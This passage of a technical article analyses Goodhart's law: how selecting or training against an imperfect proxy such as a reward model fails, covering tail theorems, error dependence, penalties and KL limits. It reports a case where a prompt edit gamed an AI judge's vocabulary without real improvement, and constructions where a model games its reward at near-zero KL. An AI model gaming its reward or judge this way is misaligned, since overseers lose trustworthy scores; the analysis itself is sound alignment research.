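Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which error distributions ensure that the average of V never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V. These are the log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian and Laplace, for which the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. For every other smooth error density, there is some two-valued V whose average falls as the score rises over part of its range.

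### The conditioning theorems

True values may also have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems for this wider setting, modelling optimisation as a threshold on the proxy. Both theorems assume that the true value V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires X to be subexponential, which means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂,

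P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

For large x, the chance that at least one of the two errors exceeds x by itself is about 2 · P(X > x). The condition therefore means that a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error. Power laws and log-normal distributions satisfy it. The theorem also requires V to have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that for some p > 1

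t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as the threshold t rises. The outcomes that pass the threshold have higher and higher scores, but their average true value returns to that of the base distribution.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, with boundaries set by a function h(t) that grows to infinity much more slowly than t:

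- If V is below −h(t), the outcome is rare to begin with and needs an even larger error to pass, so this region contributes almost nothing.
- If V lies between −h(t) and h(t), the tail of X is so flat that all these outcomes have nearly the same chance of passing. With P(X > x) proportional to 1/x³ and a threshold of 1,000, an outcome with V = 3 passes less than 1% more often than one with V = 0. The threshold therefore barely changes the distribution of V in this region.
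- If V lies between h(t) and t − h(t), both V and X must be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large error.
- If V is above t − h(t), the true value supplies almost the whole score, but V's lighter tail makes this much rarer than a large error.

Almost all surviving outcomes therefore fall in the region around zero, where V keeps its original distribution and hence its original average.

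Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. It requires that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0, so that each extra unit of error becomes less and less likely. If V has no upper bound, then E[V | U > t] → ∞, however light the tail of V is.

In the proof, c is any level of V. Outcomes with V below c need an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while outcomes with V above c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t grows, the chance of the larger error divided by the chance of the smaller one falls to zero, so almost none of the outcomes that pass have V below c. Because V has a finite mean, those few don't lower the average much. Since c can be arbitrarily high, the average V among outcomes that pass grows without limit as t grows.

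If the error X is standard Gaussian, an outcome with V = 1 is 110 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5 as one with V = 0, and nearly 15,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. If P(X > x) is instead proportional to 1/x³, those ratios are 1.95 and 1.37.

Neither theorem covers Laplace errors. They are not subexponential, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays constant instead of falling to zero. If V is Gaussian with mean zero and the Laplace error has scale b, the tilting argument shows that the expected value of V levels off at Var(V)/b under harder selection, even though V has no maximum.

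Theorem 5 depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the true value's. If the true value V is subexponential and the error X has a sufficiently lighter tail, the same proof applies with their roles exchanged. The average error then returns to its base level, and the true value accounts for nearly all of an extreme score. The true value can therefore improve without limit even when the error is heavy-tailed, provided the true value's tail is sufficiently heavier.

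### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a different test. They keep the top fraction α of outcomes by score and check whether U and V still correlate within that group. The correlation goes to zero in the weak form of Goodhart's law and becomes negative in the strong form, where the highest scorers in the group tend to be worse than the rest.

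The weak form is clearest when the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed. If the average error is 0.1, the average true value reaches 0.90 when the search keeps the top 10%, and stays there as α shrinks further.

Gaussian errors also count as weak in this sense, because each extra unit of score brings the same expected gain in V. If U and V have a correlation of 0.9 overall, V averages 2.40 standard deviations above its mean in the top 1% of scores, compared with 0.72 in the top half. The correlation within the top 1% is only 0.54, which can mislead, because it falls only as a result of the narrow range of scores there.

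The strong form appears when V is evenly spread and the error follows a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−β). When such an error exceeds a given level, the average excess is proportional to that level. Outcomes with a lower true value need larger errors to pass the threshold, so those that pass tend to have higher scores. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 2, the outcomes that pass have an average score of 3.33 if V = 0 and 2.67 if V = 1.

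From this model El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb, that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9 the rule allows nothing narrower than about the top half, and at 0.99 nothing narrower than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

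The rule is a heuristic and is too strict even in the model it comes from. The table gives exact averages for that model with β = 3.5 and a correlation of 0.9.

| Fraction kept | Average V when selecting by score | Average V when selecting by V itself |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.9995 |
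| Top millionth | 0.51 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the average true value peaks at about the top 10%, so stopping at the top half would give up much of the available gain. At 0.99, the peak comes at about the top 3.5%, not the top 14% that the rule gives. Most of the discrepancy arises because the rule in effect treats the variance of a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 as 1, when it is 1/12. The model still supports the rule's broader message. A correlation of 0.9 would look excellent in most evaluations, but selecting the top 0.1% loses more than half of the gain available at the top 10%.

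Other distributions move the turning point much further out, and with Gaussian errors there is none. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which V and X both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail. The rule would put the turning point at about one outcome in 256, but the strong effect appears only at about one in four million. If the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among top outcomes approaches 1 instead.

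Their numerical results for log-normal errors suggested that V might rise, fall and then rise again, but they warned that the computation might be unreliable. If V is bounded, Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues applies to log-normal errors, so V would have to return to the base average again after any second rise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) later extended the analysis to errors that depend on the true value.

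### What "catastrophic" means

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the base average "catastrophic Goodhart", although selection by score can't push the average of V below the base average when the errors are independent of V. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online appendix that proves the two conditioning theorems, gives a short argument. For any fixed error x, an outcome passes the threshold t only if V is at least t − x. Discarding low values of V can't lower its average, and since the errors are independent of V, the same holds after averaging over all errors. The argument extends to best-of-n and exponential tilting because both give more weight to outcomes with higher scores.

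Some readers objected to the name for this reason, worried that an AI developer could take the theorem as reassurance that even the hardest optimisation does no harm. The same caution applies to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's description of the strong form as harmful. With independent errors, the harm is the loss of gains that milder selection would have kept.

The name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses its skill at one task while training on another. Defenders of the name also argue that the base average can be a bad result. If a developer optimises a language model for safety and its true safety ends up at the base model's level, the training has failed despite very high scores. For a sufficiently capable system, that level of safety could be dangerous.

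The harm from returning to the average depends on the base distribution. If it consists of competent answers from a well-trained model, we lose only the benefit of selection. If it consists of untested drug molecules, most of which are useless or toxic, the highest-scoring molecule is probably useless or toxic too.

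## When the proxy's error grows in unusual regions

The tail theorems assume that the error X is independent of the true value V, which critics find implausible. Leo Gao, an AI researcher who has studied how reward models fail, thinks that dependence between the error and the true value is a much more likely cause of failure under hard optimisation than a heavy-tailed independent error. Other critics note that people distrust proxies mainly because proxies behave differently in different circumstances. For example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but not if its author has superhuman skill at manipulation. Ambitious plans also tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, so V and X may both vary more for them. Sometimes the dependence helps, as with formal proofs, which a computer can check even when they are ambitious.

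Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors seem to violate the independence assumption. The reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet other researchers had observed it. They favour the explanation that the errors are not independent, because answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also consider it possible that a stronger search would find heavy tails.

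If a proxy's errors are independent of true quality, selecting by the proxy can't do worse on average than choosing at random, so the assumption of independence can be tested. Gui and colleagues found reward models that did worse than random choice when selecting among 32 programs for each task in a coding benchmark. The share of correct programs was lower than under random choice by 17.1 percentage points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. The errors of these models must therefore depend on whether a program is correct. The top-scoring eighth of outputs was worse than average in only six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of which involved coding.

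### When bad outcomes have noisier scores

Even Gaussian errors can do harm if their spread depends on the true value. Suppose 80% of outcomes are good (V = 1) and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while 20% are bad (V = 0) and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero in both groups, so the proxy is unbiased.

| Score threshold | Outcomes that pass | Share of these that are good |
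|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 46% | 87% |
| 2 | 16% | 80% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.56% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 2% |

To pass a threshold of 4, a good outcome needs an error of 3, which is three standard deviations. A bad outcome needs an error of 4, but that is only two standard deviations because its error varies more. Mild selection improves the result, but any threshold above 2 gives a worse result than choosing at random.

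The general argument comes from the Gaussian density. If outcomes with true value v have errors with standard deviation σ(v), the log-density of a score s among them is

−(s − v)²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v) = −s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v),

leaving out a constant. In the first term, the spread acts on the square of the score, while the second term, which favours high true values, grows only in proportion to the score. Doubling the score therefore quadruples the advantage of a larger spread but only doubles the advantage of a higher true value. At high enough scores, the spread always wins.

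Gui and colleagues study a bounded true value V, where the spread of the proxy's error varies continuously with V and is largest at a single value. They prove that as n grows, the average true value of the best-of-n winner tends to that value, even if it is the worst one possible. In their simulations, V lay between −1.73 and 1.73 and averaged zero. When the spread increased with V, the winner's true value was highest at the largest n, 512, in all six settings. When the spread decreased with V, the winner's true value rose and then fell in four of six settings. The largest fall was 1.94, which left the winner below the average of a random draw, since V can't exceed 1.73. In one of the settings where the true value fell, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of random pairs correctly.

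A proxy whose error is a percentage of the true value also fits this pattern. If the proxy is U = V(1 + ε), where V is the true value and ε is Gaussian, the spread of the error is proportional to the size of V. If the worst possible outcome is further from zero than the best one, the spread is largest at the worst outcome, so extreme proxy scores come from there.

### An unbiased proxy with an unbounded goal

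Kwa and colleagues show with an example in a footnote that their theorem for light-tailed errors needs the error to be independent of V. In the example, V is standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is again unbiased at every value of V.

The proxy has no error outside the interval, so an outcome there can pass a threshold of 6 only if V itself is at least 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. An outcome with V = 0 passes if its error exceeds 6, which is three standard deviations and happens about once in 740 such draws. Almost every outcome that passes therefore comes from the interval, and the average V can't rise much above 1 however high the threshold is. If the error were the same size but independent of V, the average V would grow without limit as the threshold rose.

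The footnote gives the limit of the expected V as 0, but the correct limit is 1. All outcomes in the interval have the same error spread, so the first term of the log-density is the same for all of them. The second term is largest at the highest true value in the interval, which is 1. For the limit to be 0, the spread would have to peak at V = 0 instead of staying flat across the interval. Moving the noisy interval to between −3 and −1 would give a limit of −1, which is worse than no selection.

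| Threshold | Average V with error only between −1 and 1 | Average V with independent error of variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |
| → ∞ | 1 | ∞ |

The proxy in the footnote is better by the usual measure, since its correlation with V is 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the proxy with independent errors. A developer who removed the error from every unusual outcome, but left it in the ordinary ones, would raise the correlation and get worse results from hard selection. The comparison also shows that error can do harm even when it isn't largest in unusual regions, as long as high scores are easier to reach by error in one region than by true value in another.

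### When dependence changes little

Some forms of dependence don't change the basic result. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where V and X are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then

E[V | U] = U · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this reduces to the formula for independent errors, and with a = 1 and b = 0.5, each extra point of score brings 0.67 points of true value. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 0.62, because high scores then contain more error. A covariance of −0.3 raises it to 0.78, because a good outcome tends to have a negative error and must be even better to reach the same score.

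Harder selection lowers the true value only if a + c is negative, which requires X to vary more than V. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the true value by 0.25 points. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than X, so this can't happen in their setting. Even where it can, a + c is also the covariance of U and V, so the proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and an ordinary test would show this. When U and V are jointly Gaussian, a positively correlated proxy stays useful at every score because the relation between U and V is the same straight line everywhere.

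Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude more broadly that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. The examples with varying spread contradict this. In those examples, the error is Gaussian at any given true value, but the goal and the error are not jointly Gaussian, and the proxy fails at high scores.

### When bad outcomes have heavier-tailed errors

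The damage can be greater if the error is also heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, V follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. The chance that the error exceeds a large level x is

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how fast the tail falls. Because v multiplies a quantity that grows with x, only outcomes with a true value close to zero have a realistic chance of a huge error. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately (η/m)^(b−1).

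With η = 1, b = 3 and a threshold of 30, the average true value is about 0.001, compared with 1 for a random choice. With b = 4, the error has a lighter tail, but the average true value at the same threshold falls to about 0.00004. This reverses the pattern for independent errors, where a lighter tail is safer, because here a lighter tail means that a huge error requires an even lower V.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can have no limit. In their construction, V is never positive. Its negative, −V, follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. At every true value, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so neither its mean nor its variance gives any warning. Only the tail differs. The density of large errors falls like 1/x^β, with

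β = 4 + 1/(1 − V).

The exponent is 5 for the best outcomes and approaches 4 for the worst, so worse outcomes have slightly heavier tails. As selection gets stronger, E[V] tends to minus infinity.

This happens extremely slowly. At a score of x, measured in units of the error's scale, the base probability of a true value of −h is proportional to e^(−h), and the chance of the required error is roughly proportional to x^(−3 − 1/(1+h)). The product is largest near h = √(ln x) − 1. Fewer than one outcome in 10^20 would reach a score of a million, and the most common true value at that score is only about −2.7. The theorem shows that a proxy can have well-behaved errors at every true value and still lead to unlimited harm, but this construction would cause little harm in any feasible search.

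El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system in which a simple modelling mistake causes the dependence. A user rates each item as too high or too low on some scale, and the algorithm adjusts the next item accordingly. The user's taste also drifts towards what they have already seen. The proxy is the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds, calculated with a model that underestimates this drift. The goal is the same total calculated with the correct drift.

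Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, which differed only in how strongly they reacted to feedback, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest proxy score (61,099) achieved a true satisfaction of only 986. The satisfaction formula gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfectly placed item, which is more than either algorithm's total. A few near-perfect hits can therefore decide the ranking, and a small error in the drift can move those hits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the example is not compelling evidence of what happens in practice.

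### When the limits of the possible choose the winner

A proxy can also fail because high scores and high true values cannot occur together. In Garrabrant's geometric example, the proxy score U and the true value V follow a correlated Gaussian distribution, but only points inside a circle around the origin are possible. The highest score in the circle is at its edge, where V is zero.

For example, suppose that before the cut, U and V each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If the circle has a radius of 3, about 3% of the original distribution lies outside it.

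| Score U | Highest possible V | Average V | Average V without the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 2.32 |
| 2.99 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.39 |

Up to a score of about 2, the correlation determines the average V, and the circle has little effect. Above that score, points with a typical V for their score start to fall outside the circle. The average V peaks at about 1.45, near a score of 2.1, and then falls towards zero. Only about one draw in a million scores above 2.9, so a test on ordinary samples would show a strong positive relation and miss the decline.

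The limit is zero here because the circle is centred on the average outcome. With a boundary of another shape, the highest-scoring point could have a much worse V, or the best possible V. The limit depends on which outcomes are possible, not on the correlation.

Kwa and colleagues point to a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which limited resources create such a boundary. In the model, the world is described by a list of attributes, each with a minimum level. People are assumed to value every attribute, so raising one while keeping the others fixed increases the true value. Raising any attribute also uses up some of a limited resource. The proxy increases with the attributes it includes but leaves out at least one.

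Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum when the proxy was at its maximum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource without affecting the proxy, and spending that resource on an included attribute would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

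Suppose a hospital ward has ten hours of staff time a day, with a hours spent on treatment and b on cleaning. The true value is ln a + ln b, but the proxy counts only treatment. At least 0.01 hours must go to cleaning. The ward starts with two hours of each and six hours unused.

| Treatment (a) | Cleaning (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 (best possible) |

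While there are unused hours, raising the proxy also raises the true value. Once those hours run out, more treatment means less cleaning, and the true value falls below its starting level. If the minimum for cleaning were lower, the loss would be larger.

Critics of the model find this result unsurprising, because the model assumes that improving one attribute always comes at the expense of another. This is true at the limit of what the resources allow, but it need not be true where resources are badly used. In a real hospital, cleaning prevents infections and saves treatment time. Suppose that each hour of cleaning increases the number of patients treated per treatment hour by 20% of its original level. Maximising patients treated would then keep 2.5 hours of cleaning, even though the proxy doesn't include it. Optimisation can therefore preserve an omitted attribute that contributes to the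 proxy, though possibly at a lower level than people would want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that gradual optimisation can avoid the worst result if a person keeps changing which attributes the proxy includes. In the ward example, adding cleaning to the proxy once the unused hours run out would prevent the decline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists their paper among works that consider limiting optimisation as a safeguard. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses the conditions under which maximising a proxy utility function is harmful, and suggests that these conditions pose a problem for applying decision theory.

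### Errors that do no harm

A large error in unusual regions can be harmless. If U = V³, the error grows without limit as V increases, but best-of-n still picks the candidate with the highest V because cubing V preserves the ranking.

The distance a search moves from the base distribution doesn't determine how much harm it does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a search can move far from its starting point in directions where the score remains accurate. A small change can also be enough to exploit an error that is easy to reach. In one production system, an edited prompt raised the share of outputs whose reasoning an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

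Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine which errors matter in policy gradient training, the standard way of training language models by reinforcement learning. They analyse a simplified model with a single prompt and a finite set of outputs. When the outputs share no features, the model's preference for an output y changes at the rate

π(y) · (U(y) − E[U]),

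where π(y) is the current probability of y and E[U] is the current average score. Outputs that score below average lose probability. So if a bad output has an incorrect score that is still below the initial average, the error usually does no harm.

An incorrect score also has little effect if the output is improbable enough at the start, because π(y) multiplies the score's influence. Shang and colleagues prove this for a fixed training time, but the probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Rare outputs can therefore still cause damage under hard selection, because their errors are harmless only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

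### Errors that speed up training

Some errors in the proxy even help, because they keep training away from mediocre outputs. Suppose the best output has a true value of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a true value of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest all have a true value of −1. If the scores are accurate, their average is −0.44. The preference for the best output initially grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, and the preference for the mediocre one at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The mediocre output can become by far the most likely, after which training almost stops because the average score is already close to 0.8.

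Now suppose the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output −1. Only the best output then scores above average, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. They confirm the effect in simulations with the same three true values.

As a practical test, they also trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the untrained model, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

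The same analysis shows that a proxy can rank every output correctly and still slow training if it gives a bad but common output a score close to the best one. Preserving the ranking is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good training reward. Shang and colleagues used this result to adjust the usual accuracy measure for reward models so that it ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, and the experiments used another reward model in place of the true reward.

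Whether an error helps also depends on the search method, and an error that speeds up training can make selection among a few candidates much worse. With best-of-10, the best output in the three-value example appears among the candidates only 9.6% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, accurate scores would select the mediocre output, giving an overall expected true value of 0.78. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, best-of-10 can't distinguish it from the bad ones, and the expected true value drops to −0.32.

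## What small penalties do in Gaussian and heavy tails

Developers often try to repair a proxy by subtracting points from outcomes with a known defect. For example, they might take 0.2 points off every answer that flatters the user. Whether the penalty keeps flattering answers out of the top scores depends on the tail of the score distribution.

### A fixed penalty under three kinds of tail

Suppose that half of all answers contain flattery, and that both halves had the same distribution of scores before the penalty. An answer with flattery now passes a threshold t only if its original score S exceeds t + 0.2. Above the threshold, the odds of flattery (answers with it divided by answers without it) are therefore

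P(S > t + 0.2) / P(S > t).

| Threshold t | Standard Gaussian | Exponential with rate 1 | Power law, P(S > x) = 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Under a Gaussian, the chance of exceeding t + 0.2 is roughly e^(−0.2t) times the chance of exceeding t, so a penalty of 0.2 matters more as the search gets harder and t rises. For exponential scores, the ratio is e^(−0.2) at every threshold. For the power law, it is (t/(t + 0.2))³, which approaches 1 as t rises, so the penalty has almost no effect on a hard enough search.

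The same threshold applies different amounts of optimisation pressure in the three columns. A threshold of 6 keeps about one score in a billion for the Gaussian, one in 403 for the exponential and one in 216 for the power law. If the search keeps one score in a billion in each case, the odds are 0.29, 0.82 and 0.9994 respectively.

Even in the Gaussian case, a penalty of 0.2 reduces flattery only slowly as the threshold rises. Odds of 0.29 mean that 22% of the answers above the threshold still contain flattery. A penalty of 1 would reduce that to 0.13%. Halving the odds takes a penalty of 0.28 at a threshold of 2 and only 0.11 at a threshold of 6. With exponential scores, it takes 0.69 at every threshold. With the power law, it takes 26% of the threshold, so the penalty has to grow with the scores.

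In *Unevenness at the edges*, Trencseni (2020) does the same calculation for two groups of performers whose average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations. Above a cut-off of 5.2, members of the group with the higher average are 2.9 times as common. Yet a random member of that group beats a random member of the other only 56% of the time. (Trencseni gives 60%, because his code uses the spread of one score instead of that of the difference between two.) When he repeats the comparison with exponential scores that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is only 1.5, and it would be the same at any higher cut-off.

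### When a wider spread beats a penalty

A penalty can also fail in Gaussian tails if the penalised class has more variable scores. Suppose answers without flattery have standard Gaussian scores, while answers with flattery have a standard deviation of 1.1 and a penalty of 0.5 lowers their average to −0.5. An answer without flattery passes a threshold t when a standard Gaussian draw exceeds t, and an answer with flattery passes when the draw exceeds (t + 0.5)/1.1. These cutoffs are equal at t = 5, and at higher thresholds answers with flattery are more likely to pass.

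| Threshold t | Odds of the penalised class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 89 |

Up to a threshold of about 2, harder selection makes the penalty look more effective. Only about one unpenalised answer in 3.5 million scores above 5, so a test with a few thousand candidates would not reveal the reversal.

A class with standard deviation σ > 1 and a penalty of c overtakes a standard Gaussian class at t = c/(σ − 1). With a penalty of 0.5, the crossing is at a threshold of 1 if σ is 1.5, but at 50 if σ is 1.01, which no search would reach. *Variance matters more than mean in the extremes* gives a similar example, in which a class with a mean of −2 and a variance of 10 is more common than the standard class above a threshold of 0.92, despite its much lower average.

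The same mechanism made bad outcomes with noisier scores dominate the top of the ranking, even though their true value was lower. A fixed penalty on these outcomes only raises the score above which they dominate. To remove that threshold, a designer would have to correct the spread of the scores as well as their average.

### Two targets that differ by 0.002

Scores with a hard maximum have the lightest tails, and small changes to the proxy can reverse the result of a search over them. In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant draws random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499, then changes the target to 0.501. With many draws, this change probably moves the pick from near 1 to near 0.

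The largest possible distance from 0.499 is 0.501, at the number 1. At the other end, the distance is only 0.499. The best of n draws is therefore certain to be on the upper side if any draw falls above 0.998, and is equally likely to be on either side otherwise. The chance of a winner on the upper side is

1 − 0.5 × 0.998^n.

| Draws n | Winner above the target of 0.499 | Winner above the target of 0.501 |
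|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | all but one in a billion | one in a billion |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.9999 over ordinary draws. With ten draws, it hardly matters which score we use, but with 10,000, the two scores lead to opposite ends of the interval. Garrabrant describes this as a steep phase shift produced by strong optimisation.

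Small corrections to a proxy are therefore effective under hard search when the tails are light, but small mistakes also matter. In power-law tails, a fixed correction or mistake of 0.002 would have almost no effect on the highest scores.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty does not require the designer to name a defect. It makes any departure from the base distribution costly, in the hope that the proxy stays accurate nearby. The objective is E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀), and the optimum is the exponential tilting introduced earlier:

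π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(U/β) over the base distribution.

To derive this, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives U(y) = β · (ln π*(y) − ln π₀(y) + ln Z). Substituting this into the objective for any candidate distribution π gives

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. This derivation works only if Z is finite. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of training against an imperfect judge on the same result.

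Under tilting, a fixed penalty of c on one class multiplies that class's odds by e^(−c/β), whatever the shape of the score distribution. The tail matters because it determines the values of β for which Z is finite. With Gaussian scores, β can be arbitrarily small, so the penalty can reduce the odds by any factor. With exponential scores of rate 1, β has to stay above 1, so a penalty of 0.2 can't multiply the odds by less than e^(−0.2) = 0.82, the same number as in the first table. With power-law scores, Z is infinite for every β and the penalised search has no optimum.

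### How much score a nat buys

If U is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, multiplying its density by e^(u/β) gives

e^(−u²/(2σ²) + u/β),

which is again a Gaussian shape, with the same spread but centred on σ²/β. Since a shift of s standard deviations takes s²/2 nats, the gain in average score is

σ²/β = σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, a gain of 1.5 takes 1.125 nats and a gain of 10 takes 50.

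Raising the mean of exponential scores with rate 1 takes less KL divergence than raising the mean of Gaussian scores with the same variance. Tilting turns them into exponential scores with a lower rate, and a gain of g requires g − ln(1 + g) nats. A gain of 1.5 therefore requires 0.58 nats and a gain of 10 requires 7.6, with the amount per unit of gain approaching one nat as gains grow. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves this pattern for whole classes of distributions. If the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the gain under any algorithm is at most of the order of σ√KL. With exponential-type tails, the upper bound includes a term proportional to the KL divergence.

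### Large gains at almost no KL

When scores are heavy-tailed, even a tight limit on KL divergence does not limit the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove in their first theorem that for any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any small ε, there is a distribution whose average is above M and whose KL divergence from the base distribution is below ε.

The proof constructs such a distribution by first shifting the scores so that their mean is zero and picking a high level t. It then scales up the part of the distribution above t until that part has probability c/t, where c is the desired gain, and scales down the rest so that the total probability stays 1.

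The outcomes above t all score more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the average. Scaling down the rest costs almost nothing, because so little probability moves. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1 / P(U > t)),

where P(U > t) is the base probability of exceeding t. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so for every a > 0, however small, P(U > t) is eventually larger than e^(−at). The logarithm is then less than at, and the whole expression less than a · c. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence tends to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or above.

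The same construction fails for lighter tails. For exponential scores of rate 1, the logarithm equals t, so the KL divergence approaches c nats instead of zero. For Gaussian scores, the logarithm is about t²/2, so the KL divergence grows with t.

As a worked example, take a power law with P(U > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, which has a mean of 1.5. Only one outcome in a billion scores above 1,000, and those that do average 1,500. Now raise their total probability to 0.001. The average score rises by 0.001 × (1,500 − 1.5), or about 1.5. The KL divergence is

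0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.0128 nats.

The same gain takes 1.125 nats with standard Gaussian scores, almost 90 times as much as with the power law. This slightly understates the difference, because the power law's standard deviation is only 0.87.

| Level t | Probability above t after the change | Gain in average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.082 |
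| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.50 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.50 | 0.000027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000016 | 23.8 | 0.00047 |

In the last row, the probability above t is 1/t^0.8 instead of 1/t. Kwa and colleagues use this choice to illustrate the theorem for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. As t rises, the average then grows without limit, even though the KL divergence still goes to zero.

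If U is the score of a language model's answers, the model in the second row behaves exactly like the base model in 999 answers out of 1,000, and the other answer scores over 1,000 points. Someone who monitored only the average score and the KL divergence would see the average double and the KL divergence stay near zero.

### From scores to language models

The first theorem is about distributions of scores, but a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues' third theorem shows that the first still applies if each choice just adds a token to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

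The proof reweights whole texts by a factor that depends only on their score. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of texts equals that between their distributions of scores. The model's probability for each token is the chance that it comes next in a text drawn from the reweighted distribution, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives its reweighted probability.

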